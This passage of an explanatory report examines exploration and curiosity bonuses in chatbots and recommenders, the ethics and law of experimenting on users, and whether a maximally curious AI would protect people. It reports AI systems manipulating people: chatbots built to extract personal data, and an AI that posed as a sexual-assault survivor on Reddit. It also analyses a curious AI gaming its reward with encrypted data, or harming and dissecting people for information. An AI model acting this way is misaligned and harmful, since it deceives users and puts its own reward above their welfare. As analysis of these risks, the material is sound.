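A chatbot that maximises the average asks nothing, and gives minority users a result that is wrong in every detail. If the groups were equal in size, asking nothing would average only 3, so the question would be well worth asking. When people often depart from their group's pattern, an answer reveals less about their other tastes, and Park and colleagues show that the best policy may again be to ask nothing.

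A bonus for information could help the minority here. The answer to the one question carries 0.47 bits, so a bonus of more than about 0.85 points per bit would make the chatbot ask it. But this help would be accidental, because the bonus would equally reward 0.47 bits about anything else.

Park and colleagues address the problem by giving extra weight to badly served users. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the chatbot had to identify each person's two favourites and lost 0.3 points for each question it asked. Four questions gave the best average score. As badly served users got more weight, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. The average score didn't improve until the third question, so a chatbot that judged each question on its own might not have asked any.

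In the theoretical model, where a question lowers the score as much as a wrong guess does, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall back to none as concern for the worst-off grows. Each question leaves fewer preferences to guess, which makes it more likely that the chatbot will get all of the remaining ones wrong for somebody and leave that person with a score of zero.

Both versions assume that every user finds questions equally tiresome and that the chatbot knows, or can learn from data, how common each set of tastes is. A real chatbot may know least about the small groups of users who most need to be asked.

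### When does more novelty stop helping?

Recommender systems explore people's tastes by showing them unfamiliar things, and this can also go on too long. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define exploration saturation as the point beyond which more exploration no longer makes a user better off. They looked for it in two public datasets, one of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people and the other of 19 million music plays by 1,000 people.

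They ran four standard recommenders on these records and measured how varied each list of suggestions was and how often the lists included the item the person chose next. With the music records, one recommender's success fell steadily as its lists became more varied, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. With films, variety made less difference and any benefit soon ran out. More variety stopped helping users with short histories sooner than users with long ones.

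The study was offline, so the people in the records never saw the recommendations, and this limits what the results can show. A varied list scored badly if it left out what someone went on to choose without it, and the records can't show whether that person would have enjoyed the list or been bored by it.

The method may also partly explain the finding about short histories. Ayiku and colleagues counted a user as saturated at the first level of variety where success failed to rise. Someone with few recorded choices has few chances of a match, so their success rate may stay at zero from one level to the next, which would count as saturation. With so little data, chance alone could also produce an early dip.

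A system with an exploration bonus would explore most with new users, because it has the most to learn about them. If the finding does hold for people who see the recommendations, new users are also the least tolerant of exploration. Ayiku and colleagues suggest setting the amount of exploration separately for each user.

### Chatbots built to extract personal information

Nobody appears to have measured how much private information a chatbot would collect if an exploration bonus trained it to. A randomised trial has shown how much people will tell a chatbot that is trying to find out. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

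- **Ordinary:** chat with the user.
- **Direct:** ask for personal information at every turn.
- **User benefit:** answer the user's request first, then ask for personal information.
- **Reciprocal:** do the same, but also offer empathy, share short stories about other people, and promise confidentiality.

Participants learned the study's real purpose only afterwards. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal details, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer, though significantly more than the ordinary ones. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, but some people also revealed health conditions or income.

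When the researchers tried a form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for personal data, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to extract personal data.

Participants rated the blunter chatbots as riskier, often lied to them, and expressed discomfort in a third of conversations with the direct version. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants gave false details, of whom 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones. None reported feeling uncomfortable with the reciprocal chatbots, and one said it was like chatting with a friend.

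These chatbots followed written instructions and didn't learn from their results. A chatbot in training could learn which style earns the larger bonus. If the bonus rewarded only certainty, false answers would earn as much as true ones, and blunt questioning might earn the most. A grounded reward would give the chatbot a reason to prefer the friendly style, because people lied less to the chatbots that used it. Such a reward could encourage a chatbot to get people to confide things it doesn't need to know.

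### Collecting no more than necessary

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of collecting it, a principle called data minimisation. A company has to state that purpose first, and curiosity about the customer is not a sufficient one.

The value of information gives a rough test of relevance, since an answer that could never change the recommendation is hard to call necessary. But a useful question can still ask for too much. Suppose that the fitness chatbot's injured users are equally likely to have a bad knee, back or shoulder, and that Plan A is unsafe for all of them:

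| Question | Information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there any reason you should avoid hard exercise?" | 1 bit | 3 |
| "Do you have an injury, and if so, where?" | 1.79 bits | 3 |
| "Are you religious?" | 1 bit | 0 |

The first two questions improve the recommendation equally, so minimisation favours the first, which doesn't require the user to describe a medical problem, while an information bonus favours the second. The regulation also requires stronger legal grounds, such as explicit consent, for special categories of data, which include health and religious beliefs. A good reason for asking may therefore not be enough, even for the useful questions.

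The bonus works against another of the regulation's rules, which limits how long a company may keep personal data in identifiable form. If the company deletes the answer after recommending a plan, the chatbot is uncertain again at the next visit and can earn the bonus a second time by repeating the question.

Dong and colleagues recommend strict data minimisation for systems like theirs, and say that users should always be able to decline a question. One way to build in data minimisation is to give the agent a larger penalty for sensitive questions. A penalty of 2 points would stop the fitness chatbot from asking about religion if the bonus were 1 point per bit, but not if it were 3. Banning the question would stop it whatever the bonus. But if the user model still had an entry for religion, the chatbot could earn the same reward by asking about holidays and food, so the designer would need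 to remove that entry too.

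## Who pays for the exploration, and did they agree to it?

When a chatbot asks about injuries before recommending an exercise plan, the user who answers benefits. But much exploration mainly benefits other people. A video app that shows a few thousand people an untested clip may bore them, and most of what it learns will help viewers who arrive later. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would prefer whatever looks best now.

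### Why people don't volunteer

In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) explains why people who choose for themselves explore too little. Anyone who tries a doubtful option takes all the risk, while everyone who comes later benefits from the result, so each person is better off waiting for somebody else to try it.

Suppose a town has two restaurants, and everyone starts with the same beliefs:

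- **The old restaurant** is equally likely to be worth 2 points or 6, which averages 4.
- **The new restaurant** has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0, which averages 3.

The first diner goes to the old restaurant and posts an honest review. If the meal was worth 6, nobody will ever try the new restaurant, even though it might be worth 10 to every diner.

A website can get around this by keeping the review to itself and giving the second diner only a recommendation. If the old restaurant was worth 2, the site always recommends the new one. If the old restaurant was worth 6, the site still recommends the new one slightly less than a third of the time. A diner who hears "try the new one" can't tell which case applies, but the chance that the old restaurant was bad is now just over 75%. That makes the old restaurant worth just under 3 points (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6), so the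 diner does best to follow the advice.

| What the website tells the second diner | Second diner's average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The full review | 4.5 |
| Only the recommendation | About 4 |

The second diner therefore loses about half a point compared with using an honest website. The loss is concentrated in cases where the website has information that the old restaurant is worth 6 points but sends the diner to another worth an average of 3. In those cases, each later diner gains an average of 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2 points, so the gains of three later diners more than make up for the loss.

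Slivkins stresses that the method works only if the website withholds information. His theory also assumes that people know how the website chooses its recommendations and that the website is run for everyone's benefit. Under those assumptions, the diner accepts a fair gamble. In practice, few users know how the recommendations are chosen, and the company may have other aims. A chatbot with an exploration bonus may not need to persuade anyone, because the user doesn't choose which question or explanation comes next.

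### When one group does the exploring

The cost can also fall on a small group. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that has too little data to show which of two bridges is faster. Of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 can reach only the top bridge and 475 can reach only the bottom one. The other 25 can use either, so the app can choose a bridge only for them.

The app scores each bridge by its average so far plus a bonus proportional to

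1 / √(number of trips)

which is nearly the visit-count bonus used in games. After 10,000 drivers, the bonus for the bottom bridge is more than four times as large as the bonus for the top one. The app therefore tends to send the 25 over the bottom bridge to learn more about it, even if the top one is slightly faster. If the majority used a different app, the top bridge would be the less familiar one, and the 25 would tend to cross there instead.

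Sharing an app with the majority therefore hurts these drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two results in every case. In their proof, however, the bridges are almost equally good, differing by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are a million drivers. The proof shows that a small minority can bear the whole burden of exploration, but not that the burden is large.

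They also found that if users' circumstances vary enough, an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best will still try a wide range of options. In their model, such an algorithm does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. A designer with a varied population of users might therefore not need an exploration bonus.

People can also benefit from being explored. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats recruitment as the same kind of problem, with job applicants as the uncertain options. An applicant with an unusual background might get an interview because the firm knows little about people like them. If the firm guesses wrong, it bears much of the loss.

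### What do later users gain?

The best evidence of benefits comes from *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of people. Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. Su, Wang and colleagues report that A/B tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. But both groups choose from the same videos, so when one group discovers a good video, the other benefits too.

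Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. One group's app reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, and the other's did not. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it lost its reserved slot. Over three months, exploration led to a 48% increase in the number of videos that then got at least 10,000 more positive reactions, and a 54% increase in the number that got 10 million.

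A separate four-week test checked whether viewers benefit from a larger selection by hiding part of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the effect grew over time. This is indirect evidence, because removing videos that people already enjoy may matter more than adding new ones. The platform also predicted satisfaction from surveys instead of asking everyone.

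In a third test, the platform gave videos it was uncertain about more chances throughout its rankings. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose in the group that did the exploring. The average user in that group apparently lost nothing, although some may have had a worse time. A dull video also does little harm, so these results are weak evidence about exploration where a mistake could do serious harm.

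### Is testing a policy worse than imposing it?

Medical research has long had rules for asking some people to bear a risk for the benefit of others, and an independent board usually reviews a study before it starts. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Respect for persons means protecting people's autonomy, which in medicine normally requires informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks low, and justice means sharing them fairly. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply these principles to systems that experiment automatically. They consider the matter urgent because companies are trying out these methods on a massive scale and the methods could spread to transport and healthcare.

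*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay by Linnet Taylor in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that technology companies now constantly experiment on the public without ethics checks, and that people often can't tell an experiment is happening.

On the opposing view, a company that imposes an untested policy on everyone is also experimenting, but without learning anything. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an educational software company that showed encouraging messages to students in some schools but not others. The public criticized the test, although nobody had objected when the software had no messages. The students without messages attempted more problems, so a company that followed its instincts might have given everyone the worse version.

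Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants rated a hospital director's decision about how to get doctors to follow a safety checklist, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the checklist on badges scored 3.93 and putting it on posters scored 4.35, but assigning patients at random to one or the other scored 2.74. In the four studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of people who read about a policy imposed on everyone made that complaint, although those patients had no more say.

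Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this. They argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option, and that correcting a statistical problem removes the effect in the seven scenarios they tested. If 10% of people object to one option and a different 10% object to the other, 20% have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both. Some of the figures from Meyer and colleagues fit this explanation:

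| Scenario | Object to option A | Object to option B | Sum | Object to testing A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |

That explanation works less well for a scenario about two approved blood-pressure drugs, known only as A and B, because people had no reason to prefer either. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) ran a follow-up to settle the dispute. They concluded that people sometimes object to an experiment even when they approve of every policy or treatment it tests.

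Even if that objection is irrational, the argument for testing holds only when someone has already judged both options acceptable. The hospital director chose the badge and the poster, but a system that invents its own options may try things nobody would have approved.

Letting an algorithm run the experiment can also protect participants, because it can stop using a bad option as soon as the evidence is clear. Slivkins notes that researchers first studied these methods to design more ethical medical trials, which would harm as few patients as possible. In his two-option model, the total loss among T people grows roughly as √T if exploration adapts to the results, and as T^(2/3) if the schedule is fixed in advance. For a million people, that is 1,000 versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*,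 also list better outcomes for participants among the advantages of adaptive experiments.

### Do terms of service count as consent?

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta used on Instagram and Facebook to respond to accounts that seem to be automated. The system can disable an account, log it out, require the user to solve a puzzle or enter a code sent by text message, or do nothing. It predicts how each action would affect abuse and the account's normal use, and it explores by acting on random samples from its uncertain predictions instead of adding a bonus.

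In a two-week test, the system reduced automated data collection on Instagram by 59% compared with a simple rule, with no significant harm to normal use. On Facebook, where the existing rules were better, it reduced collection by 4.5%.

The test probably included some innocent people. At least 90% of the accounts the classifiers selected were correctly flagged, so up to about 55,000 of the 545,949 accounts in the Instagram test group could have belonged to ordinary users. Those users weren't necessarily worse off than users in the comparison group, whose accounts could be disabled under the old rule.

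A separate test on Facebook shows more clearly who is harmed by exploration. When engineers added a new action, the system could not yet predict its effects. For about the first month, the system's choices fluctuated, abuse was higher and people used the site less. The system then learned where the new action worked, and by the end abuse was 3% lower than without the new action. That improvement depended on exploration that left the accounts handled in the first month worse off.

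Wilson and colleagues also mention legitimate "power users" whose activity looks automated. There are so few of them that wrongly punishing them hardly changes the overall figures, so those figures give the system little feedback that would make it stop. The experiment's defence on fairness, that a random number generator chose the participants, doesn't address this, because the draw decided only which system would handle an account. The new system then chose an action based on the account's characteristics.

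The company's reviewers noted that every user had accepted the terms of service, which cover the use of data to investigate suspicious activity. They concluded that the terms gave users "a sufficient level of transparency". But telling users something in general terms is different from asking for their consent, and users can't refuse the experiment without leaving the platform.

Wilson and colleagues give practical reasons for not asking for consent. They couldn't know in advance which accounts the classifiers would flag, and people who knew about the study might have behaved differently or declined to take part. Asking scrapers for permission would also make little sense when the goal is to stop them. But they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested whether consent would distort a study like this. Their reasons apply much less to a tutoring chatbot, which isn't meant to catch anyone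 and could ask students for consent at the start of the first lesson.

Refusing may be even harder for people who earn their living on a platform. In *The Experimental Hand*, Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran found that one of the world's largest online labour platforms ran explicit, concealed and eventually unbounded experiments, which changed how much control workers had over their work.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

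Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of the AI's comments. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the one to publish. Some replies were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI posed as a survivor of sexual assault and as a trauma counsellor.

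The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without a further review. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher.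 The researchers decided not to publish their results.

One defence of the study was that research on AI persuasion matters to society. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that people who take part in a study provide a service and must be told about the risks, even if they are low.

People can consent to an experiment without knowing all its details. Velez and colleagues also studied covert persuasion, but their participants agreed beforehand to a study that might expose them to persuasive information. They didn't know which topic the chatbot would raise or which version they had. A company could similarly ask users whether a chatbot may try different approaches on them, without announcing each one.

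### Experiments without a protocol

The Zurich system had no exploration bonus, and its designers had at least written down a plan that a committee could read. An exploration bonus can remove most of that plan:

| | Ordinary A/B test | Meta's system | Chatbot with an exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to try | Staff write two versions | Staff write a list of actions | The chatbot composes its own questions and remarks |
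| Who gets it | A random sample | Accounts the system selects | Whoever the chatbot can learn most from |
| When it ends | On a set date | No set end | When there is nothing left to learn, which may be never |
| What reviewers can read beforehand | Both versions | The actions and how the system scores them | The reward and any limits on behaviour |

The last column is inferred from the form of the reward, not from a particular product. It applies only if the chatbot keeps learning while people use it. If training ends before release, the people it explores with may all be simulated, and users encounter only the habits it formed in training.

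Reading the reward in advance may not be enough to predict how a system will treat people. The teaching chatbot had a bonus for reducing uncertainty about its pupil, which sounds harmless. It began insisting on hands-on lessons only during training, though nobody had told it to. An experiment designed for one person is also hard to check afterwards, because there may be no similar person who was treated differently to compare them with.

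A board could instead review the limits on the system's exploration: the topics it may raise, the number of probes per person, the harms that staff will watch for and the results that would make them stop. Health researchers already work this way to some extent. The team behind the toothbrushing app Oralytics fixed the reward and the penalties for frequent prompts before their trial, then let the algorithm decide when to send them. Such limits are easier to set for a short list of prompts than for a chatbot that can say almost anything.

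### Which rules apply?

In the United States, the main rule on consent is the Common Rule, which covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. It normally requires an ethics review and informed consent, but the review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise. A company that pays for its own experiments is generally outside the rule, although Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

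Another reason ordinary product testing often falls outside the federal rules is that they define research as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify studies like the checklist study as "quality improvement", which requires neither review nor consent under those rules.

University research on a platform can also go ahead without participants' consent. In a study described in *Behavioral nudges in social media ads*, researchers used Meta's testing service to compare advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's ethics board let them proceed without consent because only Meta saw data about individuals. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says people in such tests rarely know about them and have no protection as research subjects.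 It considers the risk usually minimal, but recommends consent or a later explanation for sensitive or deceptive studies.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority could cover a company that lied about its experiments, but it doesn't create a general duty to ask users before running them.

The European Union has no general law on experiments on users either, but several of its laws cover parts of the problem:

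- **The General Data Protection Regulation** requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people the purpose. Consent is only one possible basis. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests", in which case users have a right to object. There are extra protections against fully automated decisions with serious effects, which might include closing an account that someone depends on for work.
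- **The Digital Services Act** requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems and to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. It doesn't require consent to each experiment.
- **The AI Act** bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company doesn't have to intend the harm. Irritating questions or a mildly unsuitable lesson would fall well short of this threshold.

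Under the AI Act, a company generally needs people's informed consent and an approved plan before it tests an unreleased high-risk system on them in real conditions, unless the test is part of a special programme run by regulators. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or grade students. The rule doesn't cover a system that keeps exploring once it is on the market, or an ordinary chatbot that doesn't count as high-risk.

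These laws would not necessarily have stopped the Zurich experiment. Switzerland isn't in the EU, and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Swissinfo reports that a Swiss data-protection official was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users. The university's ethics committee planned to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin.

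Stricter rules could also make it harder to find out what platforms do to people. *Experiments are the best kind of transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that regulators need experiments because they give the strongest evidence of whether a recommender system causes harm and which changes would help. It finds that the Digital Services Act gives outsiders too little scope to run them. Such an experiment would also have to give some users a version that might be worse for them.

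## Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued that curiosity itself would lead an AI far more capable than people to protect them. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports his argument from a public discussion in July 2023. Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence would favour humanity because it would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together.

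Musk offered maximal curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into an AI. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him asking whose morality it would be, and worrying that an AI taught to be good might flip into the opposite. He called curiosity "the best thing I can come up with", and said he would pause work on superintelligence if that were realistic.

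The worry that training could turn a value into its opposite is no reason to prefer curiosity. As Alexander points out, the same thing could happen to a curious AI, which would then prefer dull moon rocks to people. The question of whose morality to use is harder to dismiss.

Musk's more recent remarks are less reassuring. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. He adds that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job. This is a critic's summary, not a statement by Musk. In July, The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) described his attitude to AI's advance as philosophical acceptance. In August, he was arguing that his company needed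 to build powerful AI before others did, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026).

### What Schmidhuber expects

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding curious agents for learning progress, has made a similar prediction. VoiceRank, a podcast site, summarises an interview in which he argues that highly advanced AI scientists would take a strong interest in where they came from and would want to protect life.

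Elsewhere he has said that this fascination has limits. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he wrote that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most will be more interested in the opportunities in space. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone does, and will then learn most from other AIs.

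He doesn't think people should fear this. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he compared people in the future to ants today. Humans take little interest in ants but haven't set out to kill them, and all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. On this view, humanity's long-term safety depends more on AIs leaving people alone than on AIs finding them interesting.

### Would a curious agent rather watch people than rocks?

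*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) tested something close to Musk's first premise in a simulated room. A curious agent stood in the middle, surrounded by coloured spheres. It could only turn or stay still, and it could see only one kind of behaviour at a time. Some spheres stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some moved at random. Others behaved in lifelike ways: they went from object to object, chased each other, copied each other's movements, or played peekaboo by hiding when the agent looked at them. Each of these four lifelike behaviours had a predictable version and a partly random one, making eight tests.

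The researchers' own bonus was a form of learning progress. It compared the current model's error with that of an older model, which they updated by the rule

old model ← 0.9995 × old model + 0.0005 × current model

so that the comparison reached back about 2,000 updates on average.

They looked for two kinds of failure. An agent counted as indifferent if, in a room with one of each type of behaviour, it favoured the lifelike spheres about as little as an agent that turned at random. It counted as fixated on noise if, in a room with three random spheres and one lifelike behaviour, it neglected the lifelike one much more than the random agent did.

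| Bonus | Indifferent | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, compared with a long running average | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, compared with the model one update earlier | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement between models | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The three models in this experiment never settled on the same prediction for pure noise, although their disagreement should have faded. The short-range version of learning progress failed because two successive models were too similar for their difference to guide the agent. Only the long-range version reliably led the agent to favor the lifelike spheres. In the noisy room, the inverse of that agent's final prediction error was 13.8 times that of the randomly turning agent. The prediction-error agent's score on the same measure was 0.59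 times that of the randomly turning agent.

Musk's comparison with planets and asteroids therefore has some support. An orbit repeats, like the motion of the sphere that moves back and forth but more slowly, so an agent that seeks learning progress soon has little more to learn from it. But the result depends on which formula for curiosity the designer uses, since the prediction-error agent would have preferred a cloud of dust to a person.

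The agent's preference for lifelike spheres also faded. Kim and colleagues describe an early burst of attention before the agent started "losing interest" because its predictions had become accurate.

These spheres are crude substitutes for people. They followed short, fixed programs, and only the peekaboo sphere reacted to being watched. The researchers gave the agent the exact position of every sphere in view and told it in advance which ones affected each other. In a pilot, 12 adults wearing eye trackers watched real spherical robots and also looked mostly at the ones with lifelike behaviour. This suggests that the agent's preference resembles a human one, but Kim and colleagues call the pilot too limited for firm conclusions.

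The experiment is reasonable evidence about what attracts a learning-progress agent. It is much weaker evidence about how long real people would hold that agent's attention, since people are far more complicated than the spheres. It provides no evidence about whether the agent would protect people, because the agent had no way to help or harm what it was watching.

### Does the interest last?

Fading interest is part of the theory, not a flaw in this experiment. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes data as only "temporarily interesting", while the observer is learning to predict or compress it better. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* expresses the same idea as "known beauty is boring".

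Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, calculate when an agent should give up on something. They imagine an agent that tries more and more complex explanations of its data, looking for one that makes the whole description shorter. If its last breakthrough came at a complexity of m bits and it has now searched up to t bits, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly

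2^−(t − m)

Every further bit of fruitless search halves the chance of another insight, so after 10 bits the chance has fallen about a thousandfold. The formula omits a correction that depends on the length of the data, and it holds under two of the paper's three assumptions about what kind of data the world contains. Under the third, the chance is close to zero from the start. All else being equal, the agent should therefore turn to whatever gave it an insight most recently. Late breakthroughs remain possible, according to the paper, so an agent that followed this advice could abandon people while there was still a great deal to discover about them.

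People are more likely than a fixed set of data to hold a curious AI's interest, because they keep producing new data. They change their minds, invent things and start new customs, so an agent would need to keep learning to keep up with them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that a new observation can reveal patterns in old data, so an AI that had lost interest in people might regain it.

But a maximally curious AI would compare people with everything else it could study. Musk compared humanity only with what already exists in the solar system, whereas a superintelligence could create new things to study. Alexander asks whether, after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, it might find sentient lizard-people more interesting. It might also be interested in different things than we are. Alexander imagines an AI that finds fingerprints the most complex thing about people and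 grows a trillion fingers in vats. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interest as a relation between an object and a particular learner, and warn that what helps a human learn may not help a machine.

### What would it do to the people it was studying?

Being interested in something is different from caring about it. Alexander gives the example of fruit flies, which interest many scientists but rarely benefit from the attention. He also mentions researchers who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

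A simple calculation of information gain supports him. Suppose an AI has watched a town for decades and is 95% sure that the town will get through an ordinary year without unrest, but gives it only a 50% chance of doing so in a famine. Watching another ordinary year would give the AI 0.29 bits of information on average, while causing a famine would give it 1 bit. As the AI learns more about people living well, it gains less by letting them continue and stands to gain more from conditions it hasn't seen. It might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, since a comparison group makes it easier to identify causes.

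Curiosity does provide a reason not to destroy something irreplaceable. Suppose that dissecting everyone in a group would yield 20 bits at once and end the study, while leaving them alive would yield 1 bit a year indefinitely. The value of leaving them alive depends on γ, the discount on later rewards:

| Discount per year (γ) | Value of leaving them alive, 1 / (1 − γ) | Value of dissecting them | Better choice for the AI |
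|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 bits | 20 bits | Dissect |
| 0.99 | 100 bits | 20 bits | Leave alive |

A patient AI would therefore have a reason to avoid human extinction as long as it kept learning from people. But this protects humanity as a subject of study and not any particular person. With eight billion people available, the AI could dissect a few thousand of them and lose almost nothing from its future research.

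Alexander suggests that the AI would then simulate people instead of keeping them. Crude simulations might be enough, like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. The programming agents' tiresome questions to real users showed that simulated people still differ from real ones in ways that matter, so present-day simulations are a poor guide to this. An AI trying to learn the truth about people would need some real ones to check its simulations against, at least until the two matched.

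A learning-progress bonus rewards better predictions of whatever the AI observes, so learning about a simulated person can bring as much reward as learning about a real one. A desire for the truth about actual people, and any protection it gives them, would have to come from another part of the AI's goals.

### Puzzles that come with an answer

An AI might also find something that scores higher than people but that no person would find interesting. In a 2009 talk, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should aim for compression progress, a form of learning progress measured by how many fewer bits the AI needs to store everything it has observed. Science and art both help to compress observations, so he expected such an AI to value them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied from the audience. In *AI Alignment*, a later talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,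 he recalled objecting that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts a stream of data with a secret key and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device works like this:

1. It picks a random key of 256 bits and uses it to generate a million digits, each 0 or 1, that look completely random.
2. The AI records them. It can find no pattern, so it needs a million bits to store them.
3. The device reveals the key. The AI can now replace the digits with the key and a short program that regenerates them, which together take perhaps 1,000 bits.
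4. The device picks a new key and starts again.

The table compares this with other things the AI might observe. The figures are illustrative:

| What the AI observes | Bits to store it at first | Bits to store it after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television showing random noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Human writing in which the AI finds a new pattern | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
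| Encrypted stream whose key is later revealed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

A learning-progress bonus avoids the noisy-television problem because it gives no reward for data that never becomes predictable. The encrypted stream does become predictable, suddenly and almost completely, so it meets that requirement better than science or art does. The AI can keep making progress even after it understands how the device works, because each new key makes the next million digits unpredictable again. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (If Anyone Builds It), argues that such devices could satisfy the AI's goal thousands or millions of times more per second than conversations with living people.

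Looks's paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* examines a formal version of the objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. He finds that whether the objection holds depends on how the AI weighs running time. If only the length of a program matters, the AI can write a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces the first few hundred digits, so learning the key brings no compression progress. If the AI also gives running time a small weight, learning the key brings only a little. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys of 256 bits, and no real computer could try them all. Looks notes that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which are the ones the device would trap.

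This objection is about an AI powerful enough to make its own data, which is the kind Musk was talking about. The experiments on learning progress don't contradict it, because the agents in those mazes and games couldn't build anything, and Kim and colleagues' agent couldn't even leave its spot.

Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a weakness like this one, something dull that scores higher than anything people care about. The bonuses in this literature mostly bear him out:

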